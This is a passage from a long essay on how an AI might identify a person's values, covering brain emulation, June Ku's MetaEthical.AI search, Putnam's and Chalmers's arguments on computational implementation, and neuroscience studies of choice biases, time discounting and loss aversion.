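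Mapping also destroys the tissue, so with present methods the diner would have to die before her brain could be copied. Recording from a living brain avoids this but captures much less. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate is around 1 per cent of the brain. Human recordings cover only tiny areas of patients' brains. An AI could start to use Christiano's definition before anyone had built *H*, so these limits do not refute it. But the recordings must contain enough information to single out one person's brain, and present ones do not.

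### Biases and drift

June Ku, whose design uses a formal search to find the brain's decision algorithm, objects that a full copy keeps too much. It includes the person's ability to reason about what is good, but also all the biases that interfere with that reasoning. Ku also worries that in such strange circumstances the copies might stagnate in their moral blind spots, go slowly insane, or become different people whose values no longer reflect the originals'. Ku thinks safeguards against this would resemble epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to rescue a bad theory of the planets, and that it would be cleaner to extract only the reasoning. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a 2012 response to Christiano, likewise recommends finding the human decision procedure and idealising it by its own criteria, instead of leaving the hard work to simulated people.

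Commenters on Christiano's summary described how the simulation could go wrong. One imagined being kidnapped and locked in a box for life to settle a moral question, and thought the prisoner might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer would probably start by creating a very pleasant workplace and a community to work with. That deals with the boredom, but a person who can have anything may put off the question indefinitely, and early decisions about the environment could influence everything that follows. Christiano also mentioned that people who discovered they were in a hypothetical situation might revise their views about how much people in hypotheticals matter.

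The best reply about bias is that anyone who wants to remove biases must first decide which parts of the brain are biases. Yudkowsky's joke about love and friendship being in the other two systems applies here. A filter could wrongly classify the diner's warmth towards her sister as a bias and remove it before she has any say, whereas a full copy keeps it along with her prejudices, so she can sort them out herself. Ku points out that even the most virtuous people in history turn out to have had glaring moral flaws. But the people who noticed those flaws also had biased human brains, so biased reasoners can evidently correct some of their mistakes.

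Drift is harder to answer. The copies would know about the danger, and could isolate part of their community and study it from outside. This works only if the copies doing the studying have not drifted themselves, and they might not think of a particular danger until it had already changed them. A shorter simulation with familiar surroundings would reduce the risk but leave less room for reflection. Preventing drift without preventing learning also requires a way to tell the two apart, and a copy's own opinion cannot settle this if the copy may have drifted.

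### The choice of level returns

Copying also postpones the choice of level, which first returns when someone decides how much detail to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unclear which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Most current models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond. If the diner's affection for her sister depends on such a chemical, a copy without it might reason as well as she does but care less about her sister. Its makers could not detect this by asking the copy, because it would sincerely report what it felt.

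One argument for copying is that it is easier to decide how finely to copy a brain than to decide where its values are. Someone unsure how much detail to copy can choose a finer level, because an accurate finer model includes whatever the coarser one would have captured. Uncertainty about whether values are dopamine signals or concepts can't be handled by including both, since the two may conflict. Experiments could also help in choosing a level, for example by checking whether copies at levels 5 and 6 give similar answers, and there may be formal tests for whether a level is self-contained.

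This defence works better for Sandberg and Bostrom's kind of copy than for Christiano's *H*. Models at several levels might explain the same brain recordings, and some might be only simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. The search therefore needs a rule for selecting among them, such as choosing the simplest, and that rule would determine the level.

The designers have to choose a level of description again when they decide which of the copy's outputs count as its verdict. A simulation of ions outputs only the movements of simulated ions. To get an answer from it, the designers have to treat some of those movements as a person's statements, which means describing the copy at the intentional level. They also have to choose among outputs that conflict. The copy might type that it values its health more than cake, then order simulated cake every day. If the designers count only what it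 types, they give its considered statements priority over its habits.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people can treat the outputs of various processes as authoritative to different degrees, and doubts that any idealised process supplies a privileged standard. The diner's views after ten minutes' thought and her views after a thousand years are both candidates for the standard. A commenter on Christiano's summary pointed out that if people's values are partly selfish, the copy may ask for good things for itself, and someone has to decide whether "me" means the copy or the original diner.

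Christiano's design answers part of this well, because *H* would understand that only the number it submits counts. The diner's copy could examine its own cravings, decide how much weight they deserve, and submit the result when it was ready. On the other views, someone else has to weigh her habits against her principles. But the designers would still choose when to copy the diner and what the copy would find when it woke up, and the copy could change the arrangements only from that starting point.

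## Letting a formal search choose the level

June Ku's design, MetaEthical.AI, uses a computation to choose the level. The computation starts from a detailed causal model of a brain, considers the decision algorithms that the brain might be running, and keeps the one that scores best on a list of criteria. The diner's values are at whatever level that algorithm describes, whether that is her circuits or her concepts.

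Ku wrote the design as program code and introduced it in 2019 in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, summarizing it as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal intelligent agent. No computer could run it, but it gives researchers something exact to approximate, and Ku wanted to provide the same for an AI with good goals. The design therefore assumes unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the world in fine physical detail, including every adult's brain.

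### Two routes to a decision

Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines a design that represents the brain as a *causal Markov model*, in which what happens next depends only on the present state. This model also generates a causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised, which implies what would happen if one of the variables were changed. The search needs this because it considers how the brain would respond to every possible input, including those it will never receive. Ku thinks a whole brain emulation would probably serve as the model, so the design faces most of the practical difficulties of copying a brain.

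The search looks for a decision algorithm with preferences and *credences*, or degrees of belief. It also needs an *implementation map*, a coarse-graining from brain states to states of the algorithm, and the map must make two routes agree. One route lets the brain run for a step and then translates the result into the algorithm's terms. The other translates first and then lets the algorithm run. If *T* is the brain's transition rule, *D* the algorithm's rule and *f* the map, then for every brain state *b* and input *i*:

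*f*(*T*(*b*, *i*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*), *i*)

In the six-state brain described at the start, the pairs A, B and C pass this test, but the grouping {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {5, 6} fails it.

### Putnam's rock

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that the mathematical theory of computation does not settle when a physical object runs an algorithm. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, that is, every algorithm with a finite number of states. His argument challenges the plausible answer that an object runs an algorithm when the two routes agree.

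In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, David Chalmers (1996) illustrates the argument with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it. Each of the seven minutes therefore has its own set of states, *s*₁ to *s*₇. Suppose an algorithm alternates between A and B. We can define the rock as being in A whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in B whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the algorithm requires. If the diner's brain implemented every algorithm this easily, finding one that ranked cake above fruit would reveal nothing about her, because her brain would also implement one that ranked fruit above cake.

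Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to go through this sequence. A real implementation must also satisfy counterfactual conditions about what would have happened if things had been different. If something had jolted the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state in neither group, so being in A does not reliably lead to B. Nothing in the rock corresponds to any other states of the algorithm that did not come up in those seven minutes.

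These conditions are easy to meet if the algorithm has no inputs. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can stand for one run of the algorithm. If that run misses some of the algorithm's states, the clock's states with the dial at 2 can stand for a run that starts from one of them, and further dial settings can cover the rest. Chalmers concludes that algorithms without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person, but it could not have responded differently to different inputs.

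Adding inputs helps but does not solve the problem, because an object that has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs implements every finite automaton with the same input-output behaviour. With a dial and such a record, a device that always outputs zero would also implement a program that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. This would be a serious problem for reading values. If the diner who loves cake and the diner who only pretends to love it never behaved differently, each would implement both algorithms as long as she carried a video camera and a dial.

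Chalmers's remedy is the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must influence one another as the algorithm specifies. A system could fake this only if every region recorded the earlier states of all the others. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, so it could not exist in practice.

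Chalmers still thinks these imaginary giants should not count as implementations, and suggests that a future definition might require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition. The demand for separate regions may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can move an item from place to place. In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Sprevak (2012) argues that the account does not block the triviality arguments at all. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of a program's run, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. This threatens Ku's search less, because the search considers all possible inputs, not just one run.

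Ku combines Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Dennett's intentional stance. Requiring the algorithm to compress the brain's behaviour gives some further protection against trivial implementations. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, notes that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on could "implement" any program if someone paired each number with a step, but that the pairing would only list the steps. A map from the states of Putnam's rock to a program's steps would likewise be about as long as the run it was supposed to explain, so it would not compress the run.

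### Honest maps can still disagree

Excluding fake implementations does not leave only one real one. Chalmers expects a brain to implement many automata, depending on which part of it one considers and in how much detail, and says that the choice among them may depend on our purposes. Nor do they differ only in detail. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes an electronic gate with two inputs that follows these rules:

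- If both inputs are above 5 volts, the output is above 5 volts.
- If both inputs are below 2.5 volts, the output is below 2.5 volts.
- Otherwise, the output is between 2.5 and 5 volts.

If "1" means more than 5 volts, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If "1" means more than 2.5 volts, it outputs 1 when either input is 1, so it computes OR. Both descriptions have the same number of states and satisfy the counterfactual conditions. Shagrir argues that engineers could combine such gates into large machines that run two different, equally complex programs at once.

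Matthias Scheutz proposes taking the groupings from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. Shagrir replies that this suits computer scientists, who can appeal to what a machine is for, but would be circular for someone trying to explain minds without assuming anything mental. Ku faces a similar problem, because a search meant to discover the diner's preferences cannot choose its groupings by checking whether they give the preferences she really has. It needs other criteria.

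### What each criterion favours

The two routes must agree, which limits how coarse a description can be. A description fails if it merges two brain states with different futures. One that keeps every brain state separate always passes. The search then has to use the criteria in Ku's outline to choose among the descriptions that pass.

The algorithm should greatly *compress* the brain's transition function, the rule that takes each brain state to the next. Compression generally favours coarser descriptions, since an algorithm with a single state for "sees cake" has far fewer transitions to list than one that tracks every ion channel. But a description can lose this advantage if it is so coarse that it recovers little of what the brain does.

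It should also be *probabilistically coherent*, meaning that its credences must obey the laws of probability and fit the causal relations it represents. A diner who is 70 per cent sure that the cake is fresh and 60 per cent sure that it is stale is incoherent. A coarser description that records only "thinks the cake is fresh" hides the problem. But a coarse description can also create incoherence. If she believes at noon that there is cake and at one o'clock that there is none, a description that merges the two times attributes both beliefs to her at once, and a finer one removes the contradiction.

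*Instrumental rationality* requires the algorithm to choose what its credences imply will best satisfy its preferences. This criterion, too, can favour a more or a less detailed description. The dinner guest who took the medium apple, and then the small one when the large one had gone, looks irrational unless the description includes the guest's wish to be polite. Less detail is better when someone reaches for the fruit and knocks over the cake, because the person looks irrational only if the description is fine enough to count the accident as a choice.

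Ku applies the same requirement to higher-order preferences, which concern what to value or how to decide. If a diner wishes she did not want cake but never acts on the wish, an algorithm that includes the wish does worse on this test than one that leaves it out. The requirement can therefore favour a coarser description that omits what she would most like an AI to know.

*Ambition* works against that. Ku wants the algorithm to explain as much as possible, so omitting the wish counts against a description if the wish affects anything she says or does. Ambition usually favours finer, fuller descriptions. On its own it would go too far, since a sufficiently ambitious search might treat a sneeze as a decision and credit her with a preference for sneezing.

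Assuming coherence and rationality is a form of what philosophers call *charity*, the practice of interpreting people so that they make sense. Armstrong thought an observer would have to add this kind of assumption to the facts about a mechanism. Without it, the observer could not rule out the reading that the diner loves fruit and always picks the dish she likes less.

### A brain with two good descriptions

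Suppose a diner's brain has eight states. A certain ion channel is open in the odd-numbered states and shut in the even-numbered ones, and the channel never switches.

| Brain states | What is happening | Next, if there is cake and fruit | Next, if there is only fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | waiting for lunch, content | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| 3, 4 | waiting for lunch, regretful | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| 5, 6 | eating cake | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
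| 7, 8 | eating fruit | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

She takes cake whenever there is any. If she is regretful, she says as she takes it that she wishes she preferred fruit. Each of the four waiting states has two arrows, one for each menu, and each of the four eating states has one, because the menu makes no difference there, for a total of 12 arrows.

A *coarse reading* groups the states as waiting {1, 2, 3, 4}, cake {5, 6} and fruit {7, 8}. It needs four arrows. On this reading she knows what is on the counter, ranks cake above fruit, and takes the best dish available.

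A *finer reading* divides waiting into a content state {1, 2} and a regretful state {3, 4}, and needs six arrows. She still ranks cake above fruit. But after eating cake she wishes she ranked fruit first, until she next eats fruit.

Both readings pass the test of the two routes, though the coarse one covers only which dish she takes, not what she says. On the coarse reading, an AI should order cake for her, while on the finer reading it has a reason to order fruit, because Ku gives people's ordinary desires little weight unless the standards they use when reflecting endorse them.

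Simple stand-ins for Ku's criteria, each running from 0 to 1, are enough to compare the two:

- Compression is 1 minus the reading's number of arrows divided by the brain's 12.
- Coherence is 1 for both readings, since her beliefs about the counter are always correct.
- Rationality is the share of arrows from waiting states on which she satisfies all the preferences that the reading attributes to her. The finer reading gets three out of four, because taking cake while regretful goes against her wish.
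- Ambition is the share explained of two things, which dish she takes and when she complains.

| Criterion | Coarse reading | Finer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Coherence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rationality | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ambition | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Total, equal weights | 3.17 | 3.25 |
| Total, compression counted twice | 3.83 | 3.75 |

With equal weights the finer reading wins, and if compression counts twice the coarse reading wins. In general, if *a*, *c* and *r* are the weights on ambition, compression and rationality, the finer reading wins when

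6*a* > 2*c* + 3*r*

The brain is the same in every case, so whether the AI has a reason to order fruit depends on three numbers that someone chose.

The criteria settle some comparisons whatever the weights. The perverse reading, in which she likes fruit better and always takes the dish she likes less, can use the same three groups as the coarse reading. It then ties with the coarse reading on everything except rationality, so it loses as long as rationality counts at all. But extreme weights produce absurd results. A third reading could track only the ion channel and treat whether it stays open or shut as her decision. With two arrows, this reading scores 0.83 for compression and 0 for ambition, and it beats the other two if compression counts more than three times as much as ambition.

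A designer could remove one of these weights by measuring compression and ambition in the same unit, for example by counting the bits needed to correct a reading's omissions as part of its length. But rationality isn't measured in bits, so someone would still have to decide how much longer a reading can be if it makes the diner look more reasonable.

### From the algorithm to her considered values

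After finding the decision algorithm, Ku's design works out the person's *rational utility function*, roughly the one the algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value. Ku first tried to extract people's standards for such decisions and apply them directly, but came to think the brain is too messy for this. The final version simulates all possible continuations of the person and combines their utility functions. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if it did well according to the person's own higher-order standards, and if its values did not change much for other reasons.

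This brings back some of the danger of drift that Ku saw in Christiano's simulated people, though Ku's design gives less weight to continuations that have drifted. One commenter on the outline asked how the AI would recognise a distortion, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria.

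That answer makes the choice of level even more important. Suppose that in one continuation the eight-state diner comes to prefer fruit because her wish to prefer it wins out. On the finer reading this is progress by her own standards, so the continuation should count for a lot, but on the coarse reading she never had the wish, so the change is a distortion and the continuation should count for little. Running the simulation would therefore not reveal an error in the choice of level, because the design uses the chosen algorithm to judge which simulated selves to trust.

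To combine different people's values, the design translates each person's concepts into the events in the world that they refer to, then looks for something like a centre of gravity among the resulting utility functions. Another commenter objected that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether to accept a middling result or a coin toss between the best and the worst, and Ku agreed that the rankings should also cover gambles. The commenter also noted that the compromise depends on how finely one divides the outcomes.

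The distance between two people's rankings can depend on how finely the outcomes are described. Suppose we measure that distance by counting the pairs of outcomes they put in opposite orders. Ann ranks cake, fruit, soup, while Bob ranks fruit, cake, soup and Carol ranks cake, soup, fruit. Bob and Carol each disagree with Ann about one pair. If we then list cake on a blue plate and cake on a white plate as separate outcomes, Bob disagrees with Ann about two pairs and Carol still about only one, although nobody's tastes have changed. Ku's initial version takes the list of outcomes as given, perhaps from the AI's own model of the world, so the search chooses a level for describing the brain but not for describing what people care about.

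### What a computer could run

One reader of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* expected to find steps in the code that nobody knows how to compute, such as the one that maps each brain to "its rational self's values". Ku knew of only one uncomputable part, *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No program can calculate this in every case, but Ku thinks a finite approximation could replace it. The rest should be computable in principle, though Ku says the amount of computation needed may be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

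The code is in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. Ku chose it partly because a compiler could check the definitions for errors and Ku could try them interactively. Ku estimated that about 42 per cent of the procedures had an automated test. These were mostly the easier procedures, tested on simple cases, because present computers cannot do much with code written for an infinitely powerful machine. The tests revealed bugs, most of them minor. They can show that a procedure does what its author intended, but not that the criteria would pick the right description of a person.

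### Where the choice went

Ku's design removes one kind of choice, because nobody has to declare whether values are dopamine signals or concepts. The same criteria apply to every brain, so a designer cannot choose a convenient level for each person. The level of the brain model also matters less, because the search can group the states of a very detailed model, though it cannot recover details that a coarse model left out.

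But "best satisfies these desiderata" has no definite meaning until someone decides how much weight to give each one. The level now depends on choices about those weights, about what an ambitious algorithm should explain, and about how to measure compression, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. A critic can also ask for whom the winning algorithm is the better explanation. Ku calls the work a scaffold whose components people could replace, and the weights are one component that two careful designers could easily set differently.

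The choice of weights matters more when the best algorithms score closely. If one algorithm for a real brain scored far better than the others, designers who disagreed about the weights would still get the same values for the diner. If several nearly tied, the designers could check whether those algorithms give the same lunch recommendation. In the eight-state brain the margin is 0.08 and the recommendations can differ, but that brain was built to be a close case.

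## Do the values change with the level?

Nobody has found those eight states in a real diner, so they show only that a disagreement between levels is possible. Experiments give better evidence. In several well-studied cases, animals or people choose as if they had one set of preferences, while measurements or models of what goes on inside them suggest another.

A gap like this does not by itself mean that values change with the level of description. Suppose a family goes to the mountains although the daughter would rather go to the sea. Her preference differs from the family's choice only because she is one member of the family. Someone who wrote down every member's preferences and how the family makes decisions would still conclude that the family would choose the mountains.

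A difference between levels has to remain after one has counted all the parts. In another family, one parent prefers the sea, then the mountains, then the city. The other parent prefers the mountains, then the city, then the sea, and the son prefers the city, then the sea, then the mountains. Each ranking is consistent, but by two votes to one the family prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea, so the family has no consistent ranking.

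The same test works for brains. A signal that disagrees with behaviour may, like the daughter, be only one part of the process, in which case adding the rest removes the disagreement. An accurate finer description passes the test of the two routes, so it predicts that the diner will take the same dishes. Any remaining disagreement can therefore only be about the preferences that explain those choices.

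### Juice offered together or in turn

A monkey's choice between two juices can depend on how the experimenter presents them. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers*, studied this in two monkeys over 241 sessions. Coloured squares on a screen represented each offer, their colour showing the kind of juice and their number the amount. Both offers appeared together on some trials and one after the other, for half a second each, on the rest. When the offers came one after the other, the monkey could choose only later, when two coloured targets appeared. The two kinds of trial came in random order within each session, so a difference between them cannot be explained by the monkey growing less thirsty or tiring of one juice.

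The monkeys chose less consistently when the offers came in turn than when both were on the screen. They also favoured whichever offer came second (the *order bias*) and more strongly favoured the juice they generally preferred (the *preference bias*). From the choices alone, one would conclude that the relative value of the juices depends on how the offers are presented.

Choices alone cannot establish that, though. Suppose the first offer is normally worth 5 units to a monkey and the second 4.8, and the monkey takes the second. Perhaps coming second makes a juice worth a tenth more. Or perhaps the juices are worth what they always were, but the monkey compares them in a lopsided way and takes the second unless the first is more than a tenth better. On either account, the monkey takes the second offer whenever

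1.1 × (usual value of second offer) > usual value of first offer

The two accounts therefore predict the same choice for every pair of offers, so more choices of this kind could not distinguish them. They differ on whether the monkey gained by its choice. On the first account, it got the better drink, worth 5.28 to it compared with 5 for the other, while on the second it gave up 0.2 units.

Shi and colleagues looked for both biases in the offer value cells of the orbitofrontal cortex, whose interpretation Hayden and Niv dispute. If coming second made a juice more valuable, a cell that tracks that juice should respond as if to a larger value when the juice comes second. Across 128 cells, the team found no systematic difference in either the average firing or its range. The cells did not show the preference bias either. When the offers came in turn, the cells for the preferred juice did not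 signal higher values, and the cells for the other juice did not signal lower ones.

When offers appear in turn, chosen value cells track the value of whichever offer is on the screen. Dividing the increase in their firing per drop of one juice by the increase per drop of the other therefore gives a neural measure of the juices' relative value. In 52 such cells, the measure from trials with offers in turn matched the monkeys' choices when offers appeared together, but was systematically lower than the relative value implied by their choices when offers appeared in turn. If a monkey traded one drop of juice A for 2 drops of B when it saw both together, and for 2.3 drops when it saw them in turn, the neural measure would be about 2 in both cases.

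The biases seem to arise later. Just before the second juice appeared, the chosen juice cells associated with it fired less if the first offer had been valuable, which gave the first offer an advantage in the comparison. Where this suppression was weaker, the order bias tended to be stronger, although the correlation was only about 0.1. The preference bias was stronger where the cells' activity around the time of the second offer predicted the eventual choice less well. Shi and colleagues suggest that a monkey that had not decided, or had forgotten its decision, sometimes had a "second thought" when the targets appeared and, because the amounts were no longer displayed, picked the juice that was usually better.

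On this evidence, Shi and colleagues conclude that both biases left the monkeys worse off, since they led to drinks of lower value as measured by the cells' firing. The inconsistent choices arose separately, because offer value cells used a narrower range of firing rates when offers came in turn, which weakened the signal that went into the comparison.

The conclusion depends on trusting the cells over the choices, but researchers used choices to learn how to read the cells. Similarly, if a new thermometer is calibrated against an old one and the two later disagree, the disagreement does not show which is wrong. If coming second did make a juice more attractive, and some other part of the brain added the extra value, the activity of the offer value cells would have been the same.

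Shi and colleagues reasonably argue that a measure which agrees with choices in most circumstances can reveal the exceptions, but they say the link between each group of cells and a stage of the decision needs more confirmation. They also had no clear explanation for one of their results. Differences in the order bias correlated with differences in what the chosen value cells registered. But the cells' average difference between the two orders was close to zero, even though the monkeys consistently favoured the second offer.

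Even if the offer value cells give the monkey's true values, those values do not change with the level of description. The cells are only part of the circuit that produces a choice. Once an observer adds the biased comparison and the late changes of mind, the circuit description matches the monkey's choices. A description of the whole animal can include the same facts by saying that the monkey wanted one drink more and took the other by mistake. Only a revealed-preference description conflicts with the cells, because it cannot represent a mistake.

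### Patient and impatient units

The case of waiting for rewards is different, because here the whole can have a preference pattern that none of its parts has.

In the standard dopamine model, each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor γ. This is *exponential* discounting, and it never reverses a preference merely because time passes. But people and other animals often prefer the larger of two distant rewards, then switch to the smaller one when it is close. *Hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward *R* after a delay *t* is worth *R*/(1 + *kt*), fits this behaviour better.

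Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed how a hyperbolic discounter could consist entirely of exponential ones. Their simulated agent contains many small units, each of which learns values with its own γ, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the units' values for each action and tends to take the action with the higher total.

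The result follows from one integral. To a unit with factor γ, a reward *R* after *t* steps is worth *R*γᵗ. With very many units spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average worth is

∫₀¹ *R*γᵗ dγ = *R*/(1 + *t*)

because the integral of γᵗ is γᵗ⁺¹/(*t* + 1), which is 0 when γ is 0 and 1/(1 + *t*) when γ is 1. This is the hyperbolic formula with *k* = 1. A different spread of units would give a different curve, and a few dozen units come close to the exact one.

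Consider a choice between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 15 two steps later, and then the same choice with both rewards put off by ten steps:

| | 10 now | 15 after 2 steps | 10 after 10 steps | 15 after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient unit (γ = 0.5) | 10 | 3.75 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Patient unit (γ = 0.95) | 10 | 13.54 | 5.99 | 8.11 |
| Average of all units | 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 1.15 |

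The average favours the smaller reward when it is available at once, and the larger one when both are far off. The switch comes when the smaller reward is three steps away, since 10/4 and 15/6 are both 2.5. But no unit ever switches. A unit gives the sooner reward the higher value when

10γᵗ > 15γᵗ⁺²

which is the same as γ² < ⅔, or γ below about 0.816. The delay *t* has dropped out, so a unit that favours the sooner reward at one distance favours it at every distance.

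The average switches because the units contribute different amounts to it at different distances. When the smaller reward is immediate, the impatient unit in the table values it 6.25 more than the larger one, which outweighs the patient unit's preference of 3.54 for the larger. When both rewards are ten steps further off, the impatient unit gives them almost no value, so its preference shrinks to 0.006, against the patient unit's 2.12. The switch depends on adding the values. If the agent instead counted how many units preferred each reward, about 82 per cent would prefer the smaller one at both distances, and the agent would never reverse its choice.

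In their simulations, Kurth-Nelson and Redish checked the agent's behaviour with a test devised for animals. The agent chose between two levers that gave different rewards after different delays, and they adjusted one delay until the agent chose both levers equally often. When the delay on the first lever grows by one step, an exponential discounter always needs one extra step on the second lever to keep choosing them equally. A hyperbolic discounter needs a number of extra steps equal to the ratio of the two rewards, which is 1.5 for rewards of 10 and 15. The simulated agent behaved like a hyperbolic discounter, although none of its units discounted hyperbolically.

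This difference passes the test that the monkeys' biases failed. The list of parts is complete and, with the rule for adding them, reproduces every choice. Yet the person in one description changes her mind, although none of the many units in the other ever does.

Suppose the diner asks her assistant at breakfast to order fruit for lunch, because she will feel better all afternoon, but asks for cake when she reaches the counter. If the assistant describes her as a whole person, she has reversed herself, and it must decide which request to follow. Nothing has reversed if it describes her as a sum of units, but it must decide how much weight each unit deserves. Weighting every unit equally might favor cake at both times, a solution that someone who saw only her two conflicting requests would have no reason to consider.

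At any given moment, however, the sum of the units ranks the dishes exactly as she does. The two descriptions therefore match on what she wants at breakfast and at lunch, but differ on whether those wants are inconsistent and what it would take to correct them.

#### Whether brains work like this

Behaviour does not settle whether such units exist. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, asked 25 people to choose between an imaginary sum now and delayed payments, often three payments of $1,000 spread over years. If many exponential units add their values, each payment should lose value independently of the others. In a rival learning model, one payment raises the effective value of others near it. Independent discounting generally fitted the data better. But Zarr and colleagues note that a single hyperbolic formula, applied separately to each payment, makes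 the same predictions about behaviour as the many units do, so the study cannot show whether a person has many discount rates or one.

Recordings from inside the brain give more direct evidence of variety. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. In one experiment with five rats, different tones signaled that a sugar pellet would probably arrive after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In the ventral striatum, the response to the tone for the 0.6-second delay was only slightly smaller than the response to an unexpected pellet. In the dorsolateral striatum, the response to the tone was much smaller than the response to the pellet, as if even that short wait removed most of the pellet's value. The dorsomedial striatum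 was in between.

The team found the same order in how far back the dopamine response reflected past rewards. In another task, rats poked their noses into ports for rewards whose probability kept changing. The dopamine response to a reward was smaller when recent rewards had been frequent, and it reflected a longer stretch of trials in the ventral striatum than in the dorsolateral striatum.

Masset and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that single dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. A neuron's discount rate in one task correlated with its rate in another, which suggests that the rate is a property of the cell rather than the task.

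The discount factor, γ, may have a physical source in the mouse circuit that Campbell and colleagues traced. Activity in the neurons that carry the value-like signal makes dopamine cells fire more and then less. The total increase is smaller than the total decrease, and their ratio sets γ, so if the increase is nine tenths of the decrease, γ is 0.9. An observer who could measure that response might be able to tell how patient an animal is from its circuits, without offering it a choice.

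These results establish that dopamine signals have varied time horizons, but the model also needs each part to discount exponentially. Mohebi and colleagues did not show this, because they could fit either an exponential or a hyperbolic curve to each area's responses. The results also don't show how the brain arbitrates between its different predictions, or whether people grow impatient as a reward approaches because the areas with short horizons start to dominate. The mathematics proves that values can look consistent at one level and inconsistent at another. This is a plausible explanation for why people reverse themselves over cake, but it is still a guess.

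### Refusing a good bet

Most people turn down a coin toss that would win them $11 or lose them $10. An ordinary dislike of risk cannot be the whole reason. The economist Matthew Rabin calculated that anyone who refused this toss for that reason alone would also refuse any coin toss that could lose them $100, however much they could win.

The usual explanation comes from *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. It holds that people give losses more weight than gains:

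value of accepting = gain − λ × loss

If λ is 1.5, the toss is worth 11 − 15 = −4, so the person declines. Researchers often infer λ from how many gambles someone refuses, and treat it as a fact about what the person values. But someone could also refuse because they are inclined to say no before looking at the amounts.

Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia, in *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, separated these possibilities with a *drift-diffusion model*. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence over time until the total reaches one of two thresholds, one for accepting and one for rejecting. The average speed and direction of movement, called the *drift*, depends on the gamble:

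drift = *a* + *b* × gain − *c* × loss

A person who refuses many gambles may put extra weight on losses (*c* larger than *b*). They may have a fixed bias against every gamble while they evaluate it (a negative *a*). Or they may start closer to the threshold for rejecting, which Zhao and colleagues call a *pre-valuation bias*.

Response times help distinguish a biased starting point from a biased drift, while counts of acceptances and refusals help little. If the starting point is neutral, the model implies that accepting and rejecting the same gamble take equally long on average. A starting point nearer the rejection threshold makes rejections quicker, because less evidence is needed to reach it. This bias affects fast decisions most, since in slow ones the evidence has had time to outweigh it.

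In the first experiment, 49 people each considered 200 50-50 gambles with gains and losses of $1 to $10, knowing that one would count for real money. They rejected 71.5 per cent of the gambles. On average they took 1.30 seconds to reject and 1.72 to accept, and their faster decisions were more often rejections even after Zhao and colleagues allowed for the amounts at stake. No version of the model with a neutral starting point reproduced this pattern.

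To see how much each mechanism mattered, the team removed them one at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted. A second experiment repeated this with one group of people who saw mostly attractive gambles and another who saw mostly unattractive ones. The table gives the loss of fit, with higher numbers for mechanisms that the model needs more:

| Mechanism removed | First experiment | Mostly attractive gambles | Mostly unattractive gambles |
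|---|---|---|---|
| Biased starting point | 957 | 769 | 914 |
| Extra weight on losses | 364 | 1,071 | 186 |
| Fixed bias in the drift | 188 | 362 | 129 |

In the first experiment, the starting point accounts for about 63 per cent of the three losses combined, and the weight on losses for 24 per cent. Among people who saw mostly attractive gambles, the starting point accounts for 35 per cent and the weight on losses for 49 per cent. These shares are rough because the mechanisms can partly substitute for one another, but they are enough to show that a refusal rate does not measure λ. In the first experiment, how often people accepted gambles correlated at 0.88 with their starting point and had no clear correlation with the weight they gave to losses.

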